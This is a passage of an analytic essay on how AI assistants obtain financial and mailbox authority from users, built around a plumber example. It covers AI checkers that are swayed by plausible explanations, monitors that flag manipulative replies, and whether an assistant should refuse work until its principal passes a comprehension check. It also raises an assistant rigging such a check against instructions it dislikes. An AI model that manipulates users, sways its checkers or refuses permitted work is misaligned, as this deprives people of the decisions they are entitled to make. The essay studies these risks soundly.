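A second AI could run the check instead of the assistant requesting authority. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but people don't necessarily use a second opinion well. In *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), people judged whether film reviews were positive or negative with the help of an AI's recommendation. When a second opinion always appeared beside it, they followed wrong recommendations less often but also rejected correct ones more often. The results were the same whether the second opinion was presented as coming from another person or another AI.

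By the acceptance test, that is mostly a change in bias. Results were better when people could ask for a second opinion. Those who asked relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, but only where the second opinion usually agreed with the AI. This would suit a plumber who already has doubts, but not one who is sure that $500 is the daily maximum.

The separate checker must also be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the assistant. In the used-car experiment, the two assessments came from the same model, so they could share mistakes. The AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, but people still treated it as confirmation. A plumber who sees "checked by a second AI" may also be reassured, even if the second AI is the assistant's own model under another name and makes the same mistake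 about who counts as a supplier.

A checker can itself be persuaded. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested AI models that grade answers to questions about images. An ordinary, plausible explanation shifted their judgements about as much on average as a deliberate attempt to persuade them. A checker should therefore read the enforced terms and the plumber's own answers, but not the assistant's account of how well the conversation went.

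Who pays the checker matters as much as which model it uses. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the arrangement for some factories so that auditors had a reason to report accurately. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then cut their pollution.

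An AI company that hires a checking service is in the same position as those factories, because it can drop a service that turns away too many customers. A bank that had to refund part of the plumber's losses would be a better employer for the checker, though it might prefer a check that frightens people. Duflo and colleagues studied factories, not software, but their result suggests that a checker's independence depends on who can hire, pay and dismiss it.

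A human checker whose pay depends on sign-ups has the same problem, as the commissioned advisers in the savings-plan experiment showed. A technician with a fixed salary could notice that the plumber sounds worried, or that a business partner is answering for the plumber. To keep the cost down, a company might reserve human checks for the first mandate and any large increase in authority.

### Fixed scripts

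A fixed script makes the assistant ask every customer the same questions, on topics such as the daily total, the fake invoice and how to stop the assistant. It also sets how often the assistant may mention the benefits and when the conversation must end. A rule that the check ends after two attempts at each question, whatever the plumber has decided, would prevent the pushy assistant from explaining until the plumber said "OK, fine". Asking for permission on a separate screen would stop the assistant from recording a correct answer as consent.

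Reviewers can also read a script in advance. But if the company writes the script, it can write a sales pitch that every customer will hear. A rigid script also wouldn't help a plumber with an unusual misunderstanding. It seems better to script only the questions, the limits the assistant must mention and the stopping rule, and let the AI choose its words when it corrects a mistake.

### A public record of refusals

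A company could publish how many people refuse or narrow a mandate after the check. If almost nobody ever does, the check may be a formality. The overall rate can still mislead, though. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 customers, of whom 900 see a good mandate and 100 see a bad one:

| | Good mandates refused | Bad mandates refused | Published refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with an informative check | 45 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 12.5% |
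| Company with an annoying check | 113 of 900 | 12 of 100 | 12.5% |

The companies publish the same figure, but customers of the company with the annoying check accept 88 of the 100 bad mandates. A target for refusals would make this worse, because a company could meet it by slowing down set-up for everyone.

The record would be more useful if it included customers' refusals of flawed mandates planted as a test. With customers' permission, an outside auditor could occasionally add such a mandate to a practice account that holds no money, and tell them about the flaw afterwards. The auditor would have to keep changing the flaws so that the company couldn't prepare customers for specific ones.

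### A delay before signing

With a delay, the plumber could go through the check on Monday but couldn't switch on payments until Wednesday. That would leave time to ask an accountant, and some of the enthusiasm from a persuasive conversation might wear off. The British policy study measured how much persuasion had faded five to ten months later, so it doesn't show how much would fade in two days.

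A delay helps only if the pressure fades faster than the knowledge. The plumber might forget the daily total by Wednesday and remember only the three hours saved. To prevent this, the final screen could repeat the worst case and ask one new question. A company could also keep up the pressure by filling the two days with reminders or a countdown to "your first free evening". It should instead send the terms once and then nothing until the plumber returns.

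Small mandates don't need a waiting period. The assistant could start drafting payments immediately, and the delay could apply only to its power to send them. Researchers could add a group with a two-day wait to the trial of planted mandates and see whether people rejected more of the bad mandates or just more mandates overall.

### Tools that flag manipulation

AI Watchdog, the tool in the study of trips and work presentations, uses a separate model to read a conversation and warn people when it detects a manipulative reply. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared four versions of it with no tool, using 30 people per group:

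| Version | Manipulative recommendations followed |
|---|---|
| No tool | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus an exercise in writing a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Warning during the chat that people could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning during the chat that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no tool. Making people write a reply had no clear extra benefit, so designers shouldn't assume that a more demanding interruption protects people better. In one task, the AI praised a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than its neighbour. Half of the people without the tool chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got dismissable warnings.

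The hotel result looks like informing, because people avoided a worse option. But the main measure covers only recommendations that came with manipulation, which is half of the acceptance test, so it doesn't show whether people also turned down more of the AI's good suggestions. They might have, since the tool raised many false alarms. In the group with dismissable warnings, it flagged about four of the 18 replies meant to be ordinary and missed about one of the ten meant to be manipulative.

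A plumber could end up less well informed after seeing a warning beside a correct statement, such as "There is no daily limit". A tool for mandates would therefore need testing on honest explanations as well as manipulative ones.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also acknowledge that such a monitor is a second layer of persuasion, which a company with the wrong incentives could use to steer people. They want independent audits of the monitor and want it to run on the user's device, partly because people who trusted AI more also tended to follow more of the manipulative recommendations. A monitor that sent every conversation to a company could help that company identify the customers who are easiest to sell to.

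## Should an AI refuse a task until its principal passes a comprehension check?

Some people will fail even a fair and well-run check. Suppose the plumber has been told twice that the $500 limit applies to each payment, but still answers that $500 is the most the assistant can spend in a day. The plumber also wants the bills paid tonight. If the check is required, meaning that the plumber must pass it before the authorisation takes effect, the assistant gets no access to the bank account. Otherwise, the assistant could warn the plumber and go ahead, accept less authority, or work under a mandate so small that the mistake hardly matters.

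### Four responses to a wrong answer

The best argument for refusing is that the plumber hasn't authorised what the assistant would do. A second payment of $490 in one day would already exceed what the plumber means to permit. After the check, the company can no longer say it didn't know about the mistake, and by going ahead it would take authority that it knows the plumber didn't mean to give. Refusal also protects people outside the conversation, such as the customers whose alarm codes are in the mailbox.

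The case for warning and then obeying is that the money belongs to the plumber. Adults hire bookkeepers and lend out their vans without passing a test, and they may reasonably decide that the details aren't worth an evening. The check could also fail a plumber who understands the task but is tired. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill argued that we may seize someone who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them. An assistant has time to warn, so Mill's example supports mentioning the $9,800 more than refusing, although this plumber has heard the warning and is still mistaken.

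The assistant could instead accept only the authority that the plumber understood. The plumber thinks the assistant can spend $500 a day, so the software sets that as the daily limit, and the bills start going out tonight. If $500 is too little, the plumber will find out when a payment stops, which does little harm. This works well for amounts of money but less well for bundled permissions, such as mailbox access that includes deleting messages.

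The fourth response is to skip the test and make the handover small and reversible instead. The plumber could put $200 in a separate account, delay each payment by a day, and let the assistant draft emails but not send them. These limits protect even a plumber who misunderstood something a test would have missed. But small mandates tend to grow after a few good months, and some tasks, such as selling the van, can't be done in small steps.

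### Where people already have to pass

The Personal Genome Project at Harvard publishes volunteers' genomes and health data without promising them privacy. Volunteers must first pass an online exam, repeating each module until every answer is right (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, 2014, *Harvard Personal Genome Project*). Of 2,294 accounts created between June 2012 and December 2013, 1,143 led to enrolment and 674 stopped at the exam. Since 90% of those who passed enrolled, about a third of those who reached the exam must have stopped there.

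Ball and colleagues think many of the people who dropped out during enrolment realised they didn't want to volunteer. If so, the exam partly served as a decision aid. Others may have understood the risks but lost patience, and the figures don't distinguish the two groups.

An earlier version of the exam clearly did try people's patience. The Personal Genome Project's *Improved enrollment exam PGP study guide* (2012) reports that as many people gave up at the exam as enrolled. The module on risks and benefits had nine questions, and the software didn't tell people which ones they got wrong. One in ten of those who enrolled took that module at least a dozen times, apparently searching for the right combination of answers. The project shortened the modules and put a study guide beside each one. In later figures, about six people stopped at the exam for every ten who enrolled.

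Fewer than 1% of enrolled participants later withdrew. Nobody withdrew after outside researchers used the project's data in 2013 to study how to re-identify people. Ball and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had understood the risk. But the project had no comparison group that enrolled without an exam, and anyone willing to sit the exam was probably already committed.

Reverse mortgages have a gentler test. These loans let homeowners borrow against the value of their home and defer repayment. Before taking out a federally insured one, borrowers must see a counsellor approved by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD's *HECM Counseling Session Requirements* (2011) requires the counsellor to ask ten questions during the session and withhold the counselling certificate from anyone who can't answer five. The questions should feel like a review, so that they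 don't intimidate or insult the borrower. Someone who fails can try again another day, bring a person they trust, or see a different counsellor. The lenders' association, NRMLA (2023), describes the same pass mark as current practice.

HUD also considered letting people proceed after a warning. HousingWire's *New Protocol*, published before the protocol was final, reported that counsellors would have to give a certificate to anyone who insisted, with a note that the client hadn't shown full understanding. The article also describes a New York case in which a judge voided a reverse mortgage because mental illness had left the borrower unable to understand it. The lender offered the borrower's certificate as proof of comprehension, but the judge said it showed only that the borrower had received information. A court might say the same of an AI company's record that a user "understood and agreed".

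Investment rules also differ on whether a firm must refuse a customer for whom a product seems inappropriate. Under the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Directive, a firm that sells a complex product without advice must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience. If the product seems inappropriate, the firm must warn the customer but may then carry out the order. Under Britain's stricter 2023 rules on promoting cryptoassets, the firm may go ahead only if it has judged the investment appropriate for that customer.

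The largest of these programmes is iPLEDGE, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. More than 300,000 new patients enrol each year. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Isotretinoin Products* (2023) describes the earlier scheme, in which doctors put a yellow sticker on each prescription to show that they had counselled the patient and that any necessary pregnancy test had taken place. Well over 90% of prescriptions had the sticker, but about 9% of women who received one with a sticker said they hadn't had a test. With iPLEDGE, a pharmacy can't dispense the drug until a central system confirms that the requirements are met. A spending limit enforced by the bank is closer to that system than a note that the plumber understood, which is like the sticker.

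Strict requirements can delay or disrupt treatment even when people understand the risk. About 15% to 20% of patients who could become pregnant missed the seven-day window for collecting their first prescription and had to wait 19 days before another pregnancy test. These waits did help detect 12 pregnancies before treatment began. When iPLEDGE changed its software in December 2021, many patients, doctors and pharmacies couldn't get into their accounts, which disrupted treatment.

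According to the FDA's *iPLEDGE Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS)*, changes approved in February 2026 remove the 19-day wait. They also end the monthly record of counselling for patients who can't become pregnant, so the programme now requires less where the danger is absent. The programme has included monthly comprehension questions for patients, but always together with pregnancy tests and rules on contraception, so we can't tell from its results what the questions achieved.

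### Do people learn more if they can't move on?

In two trials, software stopped patients from continuing until they answered correctly. Gordon, Sohn and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of a Mobile Web App on Kidney Transplant Candidates' Knowledge*, studied 288 people who might be offered a kidney from a donor with an increased risk of infection. Some used an app that gave extra teaching on whatever they got wrong and required correct answers before the next chapter. App users scored 20.69 out of 31 on a knowledge test, compared with 13.94 for people who had only routine education. A week later, the scores were 17.94 and 14.7.

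Most of that first gap can't be due to the requirement, because the score of 20.69 came from answers people gave before the app corrected them. After adjustment for other factors, the app group scored 6.61 points higher than the comparison group before the correction and 9.50 points higher after the extra teaching. The correction therefore seems to have added about three points, though the comparison group had no second test. A week later, people who had needed correct answers to finish the app still got 42% of the questions wrong. Gordon and colleagues found no difference between the groups in willingness to accept such a kidney, so the app doesn't seem to have made people more or less willing to accept one.

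*Improving informed consent for patients undergoing radical prostatectomy using multimedia techniques* (Gyomber, Lawrentschuk et al., 2010) reports the other trial, which involved 40 men about to have their prostate removed. Some had the usual conversations with a doctor and nurse, while others used an animated presentation that sent them back to the relevant information after each wrong answer. The presentation group scored 78% and the others 57%. The groups then swapped. Men who now saw the presentation improved by 11% on average, but the conversations brought no improvement for men who had already seen it. The trial was small and had a high risk of bias.

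A quiz that eventually let everyone through achieved a similar gain. In *Interactive Informed Consent*, Rowbotham, Astin and colleagues (2013) gave people either a paper consent form for a real study or the same form on a tablet, with a video and a seven-question quiz. A wrong answer took them back to the relevant passage, but after three wrong answers the tablet moved on. Among the 55 patients who completed a test the next day, the tablet group scored 75% and the paper group 58%. The tablet group did better on questions from the quiz (85% against 63%) and on new ones (68% against 54%), so they hadn't only memorised answers. Across all participants, the tablet version took 22.7 minutes and the paper form 13.2.

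These trials are good evidence for teaching people and correcting their mistakes, but they don't show that refusing people adds anything. To test that, researchers would have to give two groups the same lesson and quiz, and let only one group continue after a wrong answer.

### How many people would a check get wrong?

In the same example, 40 of the 100 people who set up the assistant misunderstand the mandate. This time the check passes 90% of the 60 who understand it and 20% of the 40 who don't, so 54 people pass correctly and 8 pass by mistake. Of the 62 who pass, 13% don't understand the mandate. The check also wrongly refuses the other six people who do understand it, or 6% of everyone.

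That is much better than 40%, but the advantage shrinks if people can keep trying without learning anything:

| Attempts allowed | Understand but never pass | Pass without understanding | Share of passers who don't understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | 13% |
| 2 | Fewer than 1 | 14 | 20% |
| 3 | Fewer than 1 | 20 | 25% |
| 12 | None | 37 | 38% |

After a dozen attempts, as with the old genome exam, the check has almost no effect. But if teaching helps half of those who fail through misunderstanding learn the point before a second and final attempt, 85 people pass in total, and the share who don't understand stays at 13%.

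People can also get help with the answers. The genome project lets volunteers reread the study guide during the exam, which makes sense if the aim is to teach them. But the plumber could paste the questions into another chatbot, or a salesperson paid for each new account could read out the answers. Cheating would be harder if the plumber's answer about daily spending became the actual limit, because there would be no correct answer to copy.

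### When is refusal worth the cost?

Whether the company should turn away people who fail depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *L* be the average net loss to someone who hands over the task without understanding the mandate, and *B* the benefit that someone who understands it loses when the check refuses them. Of the 38 people who fail on the first attempt, 32 don't understand and six do. Refusing them is worthwhile if:

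32 × *L* > 6 × *B*

Of the 62 who pass, 54 understand and eight don't. Accepting them is worthwhile if:

54 × *B* > 8 × *L*

With *B* at $180, the value of the three hours saved each month, refusing those who fail makes sense if *L* is above about $34, and accepting those who pass makes sense if *L* is below $1,215. The table assumes that a misunderstanding has a 10% chance of emptying the account within the month:

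| Money in the account | Average loss from misunderstanding | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $20 | Let everyone through, because refusals cost more than they save |
| $9,800 | $980 | Refuse those who fail |
| $30,000 | $3,000 | Passing isn't enough; use a better check or a smaller mandate |

Reversibility matters as much as the amount. If the bank could recover three-quarters of the money, the average loss in the last row would fall to $750, and passing the check would be enough again. Counting the time spent on the check, at five minutes each and $60 an hour, would raise the lower threshold from $34 to about $49.

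The 10% is invented, and a company would have to estimate the actual figure from real accounts. The company should also include harm to other people in *L*, because the plumber can accept a risk to the firm's money but not to a customer's house.

An assistant should therefore rarely refuse a whole task. It can start with limited authority to take reversible actions, and set the limits to match what the plumber understood. Refusal makes sense when the authority is large, or when using it could endanger others or do something that can't be undone. Even then, the assistant can prepare the payments for the plumber to send.

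### Who would be shut out?

A comprehension check can fail some people more often than others who understand just as much. Suppose it passes only 70% of people who understand the mandate but have to answer in a second language. If 60 out of 100 such people understand, the AI would wrongly refuse 18 of them, compared with six if the check passed 90%.

The trials provide little evidence about this problem because they often left out the people most likely to have it. Of the 52 consent studies in the review that included teach-back, 24 required proficiency in the study's language, and only three mentioned including people who needed an interpreter. In Rowbotham and colleagues' study, 73% of the patients had a college or advanced degree. Ball and colleagues don't report the education levels of the 674 people who stopped at the genome exam.

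Education doesn't guarantee a pass either. Rowbotham and colleagues also tested 14 research professionals, mostly members of committees that review consent forms. Those who read the paper form scored 57% the next day, so a pass mark of 80% would have excluded many of them.

Any required check should therefore include help with language and disability. HUD's *Handbook 7610.1* (2023) requires counselling agencies to accommodate people with disabilities and help those with limited English. Any interpreter must be under the agency's control, which makes it harder for someone with an interest in the loan to translate. An AI could offer the check in many languages at little extra cost, or let the plumber show understanding by using a practice account.

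People can also avoid a strict check by choosing a less careful assistant. Of the 38 people refused, 32 have misunderstood the mandate. If half of those 32 switch to a rival with no check, the check protects only the other 16. If the rival's product is also twice as risky for someone who misunderstands it, total losses are as high as if the first company had accepted all 32.

Patients can't avoid iPLEDGE by switching brands, because the programme covers every approved isotretinoin product. A comprehension check for spending authority would be similarly hard to avoid if banks required it of every assistant seeking account access.

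### Who sets the exam?

An assistant that decides whether its principal is fit to give it instructions has power over that person. It could make the questions harder for instructions it would rather not follow. Even a well-meant exam can test knowledge that the decision doesn't require. The Personal Genome Project's *PGP exam questions* include one about the ethical principles in the *Belmont Report*. A volunteer could understand the risks of publishing a genome without knowing the answer.

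A failed check can also be taken as a judgement of the person's ability to consent. The Personal Genome Project (2016) told volunteers in its consent form that their exam performance indicated that they were able to give informed consent. But a capable adult can fail because nobody explained the point clearly. A plumber who gets the daily total wrong has misunderstood one term of a mandate, and the assistant shouldn't treat the plumber's later instructions as less valid because of it.

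The assistant therefore shouldn't write the comprehension check or make the final decision on whether the principal passed. In reverse-mortgage counselling, HUD supplies the questions and an independent counsellor asks them. Each question about a mandate should cover a power it would give the assistant, and a principal who disagrees with the result should be able to reach a human.

A check should also apply only when the assistant gains authority. The plumber must be able to press "Stop", lower a limit or disconnect the mailbox without answering anything. Otherwise, a plumber who had forgotten the terms could be unable to revoke powers granted a year earlier, even though forgetting the terms is a good reason to revoke them.

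### Full marks, and a handover anyway

Even a perfect check wouldn't solve the collective problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which well-informed people hand over control because their competitors have. Suppose there are two plumbers in a town, each making $1,000 a week. An assistant costs $100 a week and answers customers faster, which wins $300 of business from the other plumber if the other has no assistant. The first plumber's weekly profit would be:

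| | Rival keeps the task | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **Plumber keeps the task** | $1,000 | $700 |
| **Plumber delegates** | $1,200 | $900 |

Delegating makes the plumber $200 better off whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both delegate and each ends up with $900, which is $100 less than if neither had delegated. Both could understand this table, the mandate and every risk on the label. They would then rightly pass a comprehension check, because neither has made a mistake.

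The plumbers' consent also doesn't cover the customers whose emails the assistants read, or apprentices who no longer learn to price a job because an assistant does it. The plumbers could avoid the $100 loss only if something changed the payoffs for both of them, such as a rule that applied to every firm in the trade. A company could even cite thousands of passed checks as evidence that people chose the overall result, when each person chose only to avoid falling behind.
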